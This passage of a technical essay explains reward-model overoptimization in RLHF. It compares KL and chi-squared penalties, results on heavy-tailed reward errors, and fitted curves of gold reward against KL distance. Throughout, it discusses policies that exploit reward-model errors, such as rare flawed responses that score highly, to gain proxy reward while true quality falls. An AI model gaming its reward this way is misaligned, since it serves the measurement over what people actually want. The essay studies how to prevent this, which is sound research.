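A policy's early choices affect which states come later, so its total reward is not a simple average of rewards over its choices. Müller and Cayci therefore describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Total reward is linear in these frequencies, because it is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward, and the penalty is a convex function of them.

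The flow is then simple if we use the derivatives of that convex function as coordinates. In the one-choice case these are log probabilities, up to a constant. The reward moves them at a constant rate, so after time t they have moved by t times the reward. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero gives the same equation, so the two policies must coincide. If the penalty is part of the flow, it pulls the coordinates back in proportion to how far they have moved, which again gives ds/dt = 1 − βs.

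*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) finds that at the start of this path, where the penalty coefficient T is very large, maximising the penalised reward amounts to one natural gradient step with learning rate 1/T from the reference policy.

Müller and Cayci assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are discounted over time, and that any policy that gives every action some probability reaches every state. They also show that the unpenalised flow converges to the policy with the smallest divergence from the reference among those with the highest possible reward. If two responses tie for the top score, the final policy keeps them in the proportions they had under the reference policy.

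The argument extends to many prompts. Agarwal and colleagues note that the natural gradient update does not depend on how often a state occurs, so the policy has the same tilt on every prompt at any given time. A penalised optimum also has the same tilt, 1/β, on every prompt. Under an ordinary gradient, the policy would tilt faster on common prompts than on rare ones.

### Where the match breaks down

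The derivation works because natural gradient steps and the KL penalty measure change in the same way, while ordinary gradient ascent measures it differently. For a softmax policy, Agarwal and colleagues show that the ordinary gradient for a response's parameter is the response's probability times its advantage, so a rare response's parameter changes very little at each step, however high the response scores.

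The table compares how fast the log probability of each of the four responses begins to grow under the two methods.

| Method | Poor | Fair | Good | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | −0.72 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 3.28 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.25 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The flawed response grows fastest by a wide margin under the natural gradient, but more slowly than both the good response and the fair one under the ordinary gradient. The unpenalised run under the ordinary gradient therefore leaves the tilted family immediately. At a KL distance of 0.115 nats, solving its equations numerically gives a policy with a mean gold reward of about 1.01 and a mean proxy reward of about 1.10, while the tilted policy has 0.78 and 1.15.

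A penalised run with β = 2 still ends at the tilted policy, because that is the only maximum of its objective. Cen and colleagues plot a problem with three actions in which the ordinary and natural gradients approach the same point by different routes. So in the four-response example, early stopping under the ordinary gradient gives more gold reward than the penalty at the same distance, but only because the rare response is the bad one. If the rare response were excellent and the reward model rightly gave it a high score, the ordinary gradient would also be slow to raise its probability, and the penalised run would give more gold reward.

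One kind of penalty matches early stopping under the ordinary gradient as well. In *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) study supervised training, in which a network learns to reproduce known answers by reducing a loss, its measure of error. They add a penalty equal to λ times the square of the length of the parameters' path. Stepping back along the path shortens it fastest, so the penalty pulls directly against the gradient of the loss. The parameters therefore follow their original path and stop where 2λ times the path length equals the size of the loss gradient.

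Penalising the straight-line distance from the starting parameters works differently. Whittle and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts θ₁θ₂x and is trained on a single point, where x = 1 and the answer is 1. Every pair of parameters whose product is 1 fits perfectly. Unpenalised training stops at one such pair, but even a tiny straight-line penalty then makes the parameters move along the curve of perfect fits to a different pair. They prove that this happens in general in wide networks whose internal features change during training.

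In tests on predicting age from photographs and scores from Yelp reviews, strong straight-line penalties made predictions on new data much worse, while strong path-length penalties made them only slightly worse. With weak penalties and early stopping, all the methods performed about equally.

These results concern supervised learning rather than RLHF, and straight-line distance between parameters is not the same as KL divergence. They still suggest caution, because a KL penalty also measures how far the policy is from its starting point rather than the length of the path it took. Under the natural gradient this distinction doesn't matter, but in a network trained by other means, a KL penalty could change the path training takes.

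Language-model training departs from the ideal in several other ways. The same parameters determine the probability of every response, so raising the probability of one changes the probabilities of others that resemble it, including rare ones. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so its updates follow neither the ordinary nor the natural gradient. Whittle and colleagues leave its effect on their result as an open problem. Training also uses only sampled responses, and a response with 1% probability is missing from a batch of 64 independent samples more than half the time.

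PPO's clipping adds a further distortion. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, use the tilted policy as an idealised target but warn that real updates need not match it because of clipping and the rescaling of advantages. With their values of β = 0.001 and rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^1000, or about 2 × 10^434. If a run with such a weak penalty ends with only a modest tilt, the length of training has limited it and the penalty has had little effect.

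Under the ideal theory, the proxy curves should overlap as well as the gold curves, but in 2022 only the gold curves did. A tilted policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its distance. The unpenalised runs had lower proxy reward than penalised runs at the same distance, so they cannot have been following the tilted family. A penalty that drew the policy back towards that family would produce a proxy gap in the direction that Gao and colleagues observed. But the theory does not require two policies with different proxy rewards to have the same gold reward. In the four-response example, the ordinary-gradient policy and the tilted policy differed by only 0.05 in proxy reward but by 0.23 in gold reward. The overlap of the gold curves in 2022 therefore needs further explanation.

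## When the form of the penalty matters

Retuning β only changes how far a policy is tilted, but a penalty that measures movement differently can produce policies with more gold reward at the same KL distance. The main candidate is χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which penalizes a policy far more than KL does for making a rare response common.

### Rare responses at a low price

If training raises a response's probability from q under the reference policy to α, and scales down the probability of every other response by the same factor, the KL distance is roughly α · log(α/q). Raising a one-in-a-billion response to 1% gives a KL distance of only 0.15 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.015 points, so the change increases the penalized reward if the reward model scores that response just over 1.5 points above average.

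*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors on rare responses are large enough, a policy can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL distance. The theorem applies to heavy-tailed rewards. A random quantity X is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution.

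If the proxy rewards of responses drawn from the reference policy have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy meets both. One such policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above a threshold t to m/t, where m is the desired increase in mean reward. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they add at least about m to the mean. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (m/t) · log(1/P(X > t)), where X is the proxy reward of a response drawn from the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold brings the KL divergence toward zero without reducing the gain.

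For example, let P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. With m = 10 and a threshold of 10,000, the policy gains about 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. With a threshold of 1,000,000, it gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the mean of a light-tailed quantity can rise only slightly when the KL distance from the reference is small. So if true quality is light-tailed and the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies close to the reference in KL distance have enormous proxy reward but almost the same true quality as the reference. The same holds for text generated token by token, because the reward depends only on the finished response.

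The derivation of the tilted policy also fails when the tail is heavy, because the normalising sum Z(s) is infinite for every s above 0 and the penalised objective therefore has no maximum at any β. Strictly, this cannot happen to a language model with a length limit, because it has finitely many possible responses and therefore a highest score. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

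Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality have the opposite effect. If the proxy reward is quality V plus error X, then exp(s(V + X)) is exp(sV) times exp(sX), so tilting by the proxy also tilts V by its own value. Kwa and colleagues conclude that mean quality rises without limit as β falls to zero, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. (The argument needs tails thinner than every exponential, like those of a normal distribution. With an exponential tail, the tilted policy stops existing once β is too small.)

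That result depends heavily on independence, and a weaker condition may not be enough. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a reward model that is right on average at every level of quality. Quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model errs only on responses with quality between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with mean zero and variance 4. The highest scores then come almost entirely from those middling responses. However high a developer sets the score threshold, the average quality of the responses above it ends up no higher than 1.

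### Tails of real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the Llama responses looked roughly normal. The distribution of Starling's scores on random text was ambiguous because of an outlier.

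Sampling seldom finds extreme cases, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored too highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, and the Llama model was extremely unlikely to generate it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

These results suggest light-tailed errors, though the samples and the search each covered only a tiny part of the possible text. But light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues observed plenty of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, because text that exploits a reward model tends to be bad. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open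 ones.

Even with a heavy tail, training may not find the near-zero-KL policies in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues expect a run with a fixed β to increase both reward and KL distance, which might still improve quality. They worry more about runs that adjust β to hold KL distance at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Such a run can keep raising its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and they argue that it would lose quality rather than make the exploits less frequent. They did not test this in training.

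### From exponential to linear weights

The χ² divergence of a policy from the reference is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(y) · (w(y) − 1)², where w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y)

The ratio w is how many times more likely a response has become. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's own responses, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 1% gives a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

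Now let training maximise E[r] − (λ/2) · χ²(π ‖ π₀), where r is the proxy reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Per unit of reference probability, a small increase in w(y) adds reward at the rate r(y) and penalty at the rate λ(w(y) − 1). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same for every response that keeps any probability, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would help. Solving for the ratio gives

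w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − c)/λ)

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's ratio therefore grows linearly with its proxy reward, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Any response scoring below c disappears.

In the four-response example, λ = 0.72 makes c zero, and the ratios are 0 for the poor response, 1.39 for the fair one, 2.78 for the good one and 5.56 for the flawed one. The table compares this policy with the tilted policy at the same KL distance.

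| Policy | Poor | Fair | Good | Flawed | KL distance (nats) | χ² divergence | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Tilted, s = 1.11 | 0.125 | 0.227 | 0.437 | 0.211 | 0.77 | 4.67 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
| χ² penalty, λ = 0.72 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.528 | 0.056 | 0.77 | 1.35 | 1.69 | 1.25 |

The tilted policy makes the flawed response 21 times as likely as before. The χ² policy makes it 5.6 times as likely and instead uses its KL distance to eliminate the poor response. Its gold reward is 1.25, and the most any tilted policy reaches in this example is 0.78, so no choice of β or stopping time under the ideal theory would match it.

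This large gap depends on where the reward model is wrong. Here its one error is on a rare response scored far above the rest, where linear and exponential weights differ most. If that response really deserved its score of 4, the tilted policy would be better, at 1.95 versus 1.69. It would also be better, at 0.20 versus −0.42, if the reward model were right about that response but the "good" one were really worth −2. When the policy moves only a little, the choice of penalty hardly matters, because an exponential is nearly linear over a short range.

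A χ² penalty can also be too weak. In this example, gold reward peaks at λ = 0.72 and falls to 0.56 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.02, the policy produces only the flawed response.

### What χ² can guarantee

Write e for the reward model's error, proxy minus gold, and σₑ for the standard deviation of that error under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|E_π[e] − E_π₀[e]| ≤ σₑ · √χ²(π ‖ π₀)

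A given χ² divergence therefore limits how much a policy can increase the average error, whatever the shape of the error distribution and however the errors relate to quality. KL divergence gives no such limit from the standard deviation alone. In the power-law example, the policy that gained 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a χ² divergence of about a million. The χ² bound also fails if the tail is heavy enough to make the variance of the errors infinite.

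Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this inequality into a guarantee about true reward. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation ρ above zero under the starting policy, and make no assumption about other policies. They prove that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

where both standard deviations are again those under the starting policy. If the right-hand side is positive, true reward must have risen. In the four-response example ρ is 0.58, and the formula guarantees the χ² policy a gain of at least 0.34, when its actual gain is 0.61. For the tilted policy it guarantees only that the loss is no more than 0.45, and the actual loss is 0.38.

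The guarantee prevents harm more reliably than it produces improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any ρ between 0 and 1, there are problems where a better policy exists but no policy brings the right-hand side above zero. A developer would also have to estimate ρ, which requires some measurement of true reward.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) ask how much a policy can safely learn from a fixed set of n human comparisons. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO rearranges the tilted-policy formula so that each response has an implied reward of β · log w, up to a constant, and trains the policy to make these rewards fit people's choices. Their method, χPO, replaces log w with w + log w, which corresponds to penalizing χ² and KL together. The KL part keeps every probability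 above zero, as the rearrangement requires, and its weight can be as small as the developer likes.

With rewards between 0 and R, the combined penalty limits w to roughly 1 + R/β, while a KL penalty alone allows it to reach roughly e^(R/β). If R/β is 10, the limits are about 11 and 22,000.

The main theorem for χPO compares the trained policy with any other policy a developer might have wanted. If β is suited to that comparison policy, the trained policy's true reward falls short of it by at most a constant times √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C is 1 plus the comparison policy's χ² divergence from the reference. C is small when the preference data cover the comparison policy well, so χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as that policy with enough data. The corresponding guarantees for methods like DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

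The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the compared responses came from the reference policy, and that the network can represent the ideal penalised policy. Its constant also grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the shortfall shrinks with more data than for predicting how large the shortfall will be in a real run.

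Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between KL and χ² penalties with four responses. The first has a reward of ½ and makes up half of the reference policy's output. The second and third are so rare that n comparisons may include neither; one has a reward of 1 and the other is worthless. The fourth makes up the rest of the output and is also worthless. Without data on the two rare responses, the fitted model may swap their rewards. If it does, then for n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, a KL penalty gives the worthless rare response a probability of 96%, while a χ² penalty gives it 0.6%. A larger β would prevent this here, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which DPO fails for every β.

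### Actions taken and states visited

For systems that act repeatedly, the usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for instead comparing how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin controller. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less at each step than the starting policy would. The action probabilities stay close, but the small reductions accumulate and take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states visited would reflect that change. They also prove that, for a broad family of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and χ², there are cases in which a policy improves the penalised objective while true reward falls.

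They tested both kinds of penalty with PPO, training a second network to estimate how far the visited states had shifted. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with each penalty's best coefficient.

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic control | Traffic (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
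| KL, actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| χ², actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 | – |
| χ², states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | – |

In the glucose task, including states in the comparison made far more difference than switching from KL to χ². The language-model column has no separate results for states because penalties with and without them are equivalent when a model writes one response to one prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, where the outside world also affects what comes next.

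### Does the worst case describe trained models?

The χ² bound covers the worst errors possible at a given standard deviation, but real reward models may make milder ones. If errors are normally distributed under the reference policy, KL is enough to bound the damage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a standard inequality to prove that selection can raise the mean of a normal quantity by at most σ · √(2 · KL). The paper applies this to true reward, but the same proof works for error.

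In that case the χ² bound is also very loose. If the errors are normally distributed and the reward model's scores depend only on those errors, picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses raises the average error by 3.2 standard deviations. The KL bound is 3.4 standard deviations, and the χ² bound is 22. A developer who set the penalty by the χ² bound would reject many safe policies.

Some evidence supports the milder picture. Kwa and colleagues found roughly normal scores, and the experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws*, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, also fit it. The normal model predicts that the highest gold reward a policy can reach grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, and this curve fitted the results closely (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). But the fit concerns average gains, so it is only indirect evidence about extreme errors.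 Both papers also relied mainly on sampled responses, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its reference. The policy behind the fridge summary was 250 nats away, and even thousands of samples would almost never contain the kind of text such a policy writes.

Results from trained language models favour χ² only weakly. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. At β = 0.005, after four passes through the data, χPO had a win rate of 51.6% and DPO had 0.5%. But at their best settings, χPO reached 56.5% and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the noise. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference at the same β, and DPO did best about halfway through its first pass, so stopping early might have avoided much of its collapse. In the language-model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, χ² scored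 16.94 and KL 16.81, with standard deviations across runs of 0.07 and 0.27. Neither comparison held KL distance fixed, so neither shows that χ² raises the gold–KL frontier.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) makes a comparison much closer to that test, using simulated robots. At each step, the planner samples 256 possible action sequences around the plan of a policy trained by imitation. A reward model learned from preferences scores each sequence, and the robot executes the first action of their weighted average. Exponential weights make this a small-scale version of the tilted policy, with the 256 sequences as the reference. Bakshi and Bose prove that when only the standard deviation of the reward model's errors is known, linear χ² weights give the best guaranteed result, provided that λ · √χ² equals that standard deviation. If the errors vary as much as the scores, no weighting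 can guarantee any gain.

They estimated the errors from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals and used them to set λ. With ordinary exponential weights and aggressive optimisation, a robot arm scored 504 at opening a drawer and 436 at sliding a plate. With the calibrated χ² rule, it scored 840 and 959. Averaging the 256 sequences equally, without the reward model, scored even higher, at 852 and 1,051, so the rule succeeded on these tasks by making very little use of a bad reward model.

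When Bakshi and Bose plotted true return against √KL, the exponential and χ² weights gave similar returns at equal distances. They conclude that χ² helped mainly by moving less from the reference, which is also how Gao and colleagues' KL penalty affected gold reward. The match was loose, since a curve fitted to the exponential results predicted the χ² results with errors of 16% to 57% of their spread. χ² also had little chance to show an advantage in the planner, because all 256 sequences have the same reference probability and none is rarer than 1 in 256. A language model can write responses many orders of magnitude rarer.

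## Gold reward as a function of distance travelled

If gold reward depends only on how far a policy has travelled, one curve should describe every run of a given training method. Gao and colleagues fitted such curves to best-of-n sampling and to PPO runs without a KL penalty. Their formulas give the distance at which gold reward peaks and show how a better reward model moves that peak.

### Two curves and their peaks

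Write d for the square root of KL distance, and measure gold reward from the reference policy's average, so that it is zero at d = 0. The fitted curves are

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b differ by method and reward model. In both curves, the first term raises gold reward in proportion to distance, while the second grows faster and eventually outweighs the first.

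The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. A caption in the paper's appendix gives a/2b as the highest gold score, but it is the distance at which that score occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b · log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance.

The table shows an example with invented coefficients: a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.45 and b = 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

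| KL distance (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 55 | 7.4 | – | 1.11 |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.05 |
| 400 | 20 | – | 0.01 |

With best-of-n sampling, gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, and falls back to its starting value by 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at 55 nats and returns to its starting value only at around 400.

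Every reinforcement-learning curve of this form has the same shape once distance and reward are divided by their values at the peak. If x is the fraction of the peak distance, gold reward is x(1 − log x) times its maximum. A run that stops at half the peak distance reaches 85% of the maximum, and one that stops at twice the peak distance ends at 61%. For best-of-n the fraction is x(2 − x), which gives 75% at half the peak distance and zero at twice. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses less by stopping too early than too late by the same factor.

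### How firmly the data support the formulas

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted new gold scores well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, although this extended the range of d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. They also fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the early part of each run and compared it with the rest, but they had already seen whole runs when they chose that formula.

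The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the reference policy, because its slope there is infinite. In the ideal case, a slightly tilted policy gains gold reward in proportion to d, so the slope should be finite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes it finite, but the resulting curve extrapolated much worse. Using a power of d instead adds a third coefficient, and the best fits used small powers, which behave almost like a logarithm.

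Later work found a similar rise and fall but did not settle the curve's exact shape. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, using seven penalty strengths. In place of gold reward, they used the win rate when GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula.

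### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues found that b fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For best-of-n, a also changed smoothly, but for reinforcement learning a single value of a worked for every size. Since log d is zero at d = 1, the fitted reinforcement learning curves all give the same gold reward at 1 nat, and larger reward models give higher gold reward only beyond that point.

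In reinforcement learning, the distance at which gold reward peaks grows exponentially with a/b, so a small change in b can move the peak a long way. In the invented case, cutting b by a tenth, from 0.15 to 0.135, moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises its height from 1.11 to 1.39.

More preference data also improved gold reward, though the coefficients a and b did not follow a clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not change gold reward, while one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

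Policy size made surprisingly little difference. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, first with a 12-million-parameter reward model and then with a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

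They suggest, based on Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, that a larger reference policy may simply be a better prior. The reward model would still make the same mistakes, and it would take about as much reweighting to expose them as with a smaller policy. This is only a hypothesis, and two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In Rafailov and colleagues' later experiments with DPO, a 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while a 6.9-billion-parameter model was much less prone to it. DPO has no separate reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model. The result is therefore compatible with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that larger reward models help.

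Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with a 4-billion-parameter language model as the judge. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320. When the judge gave only a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy was still close to its best at step 450. These peaks are measured in training steps, and the larger policy may have travelled further by step 130. Raychev and colleagues do not use their KL records to check this, partly because some of the records had been smoothed.

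### What distance predicts

In the 2022 results, the curves of gold reward against KL distance overlap for different values of the KL penalty coefficient β. For PPO with a fixed reward model and fixed settings, a policy's KL distance and the fitted curve are therefore enough to estimate its gold reward, and knowing β as well would not improve the estimate. Setting β is one way of choosing a distance and has no separate effect on gold reward.

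The prediction is for an average over many prompts, and individual prompts can deviate from it. On the riddle about holes and water, for instance, best-of-n's gold score fell below zero between the sponge answer at n = 10 and the pothole answer at n = 30,000.

KL distance remains a poor guide for comparing different methods, because PPO uses much more of it than best-of-n. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, since each of the n samples has only its original chance of being that response. Its KL distance therefore cannot exceed log n. In PPO, each update starts from the policy the previous update produced, so the changes accumulate and the KL distance has no such cap.

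*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual formula for best-of-n's distance, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely responses, best-of-n can never move more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 10 nats at n = 60,000. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is much less than 1. At n = 60,000, every response would need a probability much lower than one in 3.6 billion, which is plausible for a long answer but not for a short one like "A sponge". Where the formula overstates the distance, best-of-n reaches a given gold reward at an even smaller distance than the 2022 plots suggest.

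The extra KL seems to come from gradient training and not from the penalised objective. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest reward any policy could earn at each KL distance, which is the tilted policy's reward. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n was on or near this limit at every distance. PPO was far below it, even after extensive tuning, and so was GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each response against others written for the same prompt. These results concern the reward used for training, so they do not show how much the extra KL lowered gold reward.

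*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) provides theoretical support for the best-of-n result. It proves that best-of-n comes close to the tilted policy as n grows, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the proof assumes a linear reward and a language model without memory.

Even within one method, KL distance is an imperfect measure of how much a policy has changed in ways that matter. Some changes increase KL distance without affecting either reward, like the wasteful policy's shift from A₁ to A₂. Gao and colleagues also note that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. For example, if a policy responds as before to 999 of 1,000 prompts but always answers the other with a response that previously had a one-in-a-million chance, its average KL distance is only 0.014 nats.

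Proxy reward is another possible measure of optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike, though PPO began with a larger gap between the two rewards and peaked at a higher gold reward. But plotting the runs with different penalties against proxy reward would separate their overlapping gold curves.

### Does distance explain the decline?

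Gao and colleagues discuss two main reasons why a proxy might mislead. Both are versions of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target.

One reason is noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then on average the gold share of any gain in proxy reward is

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

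If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, two thirds of the gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. The proxy overestimates the improvement, but gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues did see it fall, so either the noise was not of this kind or something else was also happening.

Best-of-n and tilting both favour responses with higher proxy reward. Among responses with equal noise, those with higher proxy reward also have higher gold reward, so noise of any shape that is independent of quality cannot push average gold reward below its starting level. If a best-of-n curve drops below zero, the reward model's errors must be related to quality, as Kwa and colleagues suspected.

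The other reason is that the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length. A policy that optimises for length soon writes answers much longer than any in the data, and at that point extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of failure to cause most of the decline. They link it to b, and they link noise to how far a falls below the slope of the proxy reward.

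That division makes more sense for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial slope, before the reward model has had to score unfamiliar text. In the reinforcement-learning formula, a depends on the unit of KL. Changing from nats to bits multiplies d by 1.2, and the new a then includes part of the old b, so a cannot be a measure of noise alone.

Distance itself does not seem to cause the decline in gold reward. Best-of-n can already be losing gold reward at a distance where PPO is still improving. A run that travels further also usually has more updates, a higher proxy reward and text less like the reward model's training data, and changing β changes several of these at once. In the ideal case, gold reward falls when its covariance with proxy reward turns negative, and distance only measures how far along the path this happens. The decline should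 therefore depend on what the reward model has learned, which depends partly on how many comparisons it was trained on.

### How much data a distance needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a law that combines distance with the amount of preference data. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL distance. In their model, the highest possible gain in gold reward grows as

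√min(log M, K)

The model treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any prompt, a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers. The reference policy chooses among them without knowing their rewards, and the trained policy can use the comparisons. Its gain is then at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The part involving K is the bound for normal quantities used earlier, and its proof is short. For a policy π, a reference π₀ and any function f, a standard inequality gives

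E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[exp(f)]

Let f be t times the response's gold reward above the average, for some positive number t. Under the reference policy this is normally distributed, and the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) had already proved a √KL bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

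Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, for a tilted policy, the exact gain in the reward used for tilting, which the bound only limits, is β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the earlier four-response example with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.595 and 0.464 nats, so the proxy reward rises by 1.06.

The part involving M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so choosing one of them gives an average reward. At best it finds the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which has an expected value of about σ√(2 log(2pM)). To show that a policy can come close, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses, which reveals the full ranking of the group. The resulting gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2 when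 M and K are large.

The advice is to set the KL limit near log(pM). A smaller limit gives up possible improvement, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If p is 1%, the data term in the bound is 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. Doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats. Because developers do not know p, the advice is more useful for deciding how fast to raise a limit as data grows than for choosing the initial limit.

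The bound also levels off as K increases, while the 2022 curves turn down. It limits what the best possible use of the data could achieve, and does not measure how much gold reward a policy loses by moving too far from its starting point.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 preferences from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they tried many values of n on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then repeated the procedure with tilting, using the reweighting method described earlier.

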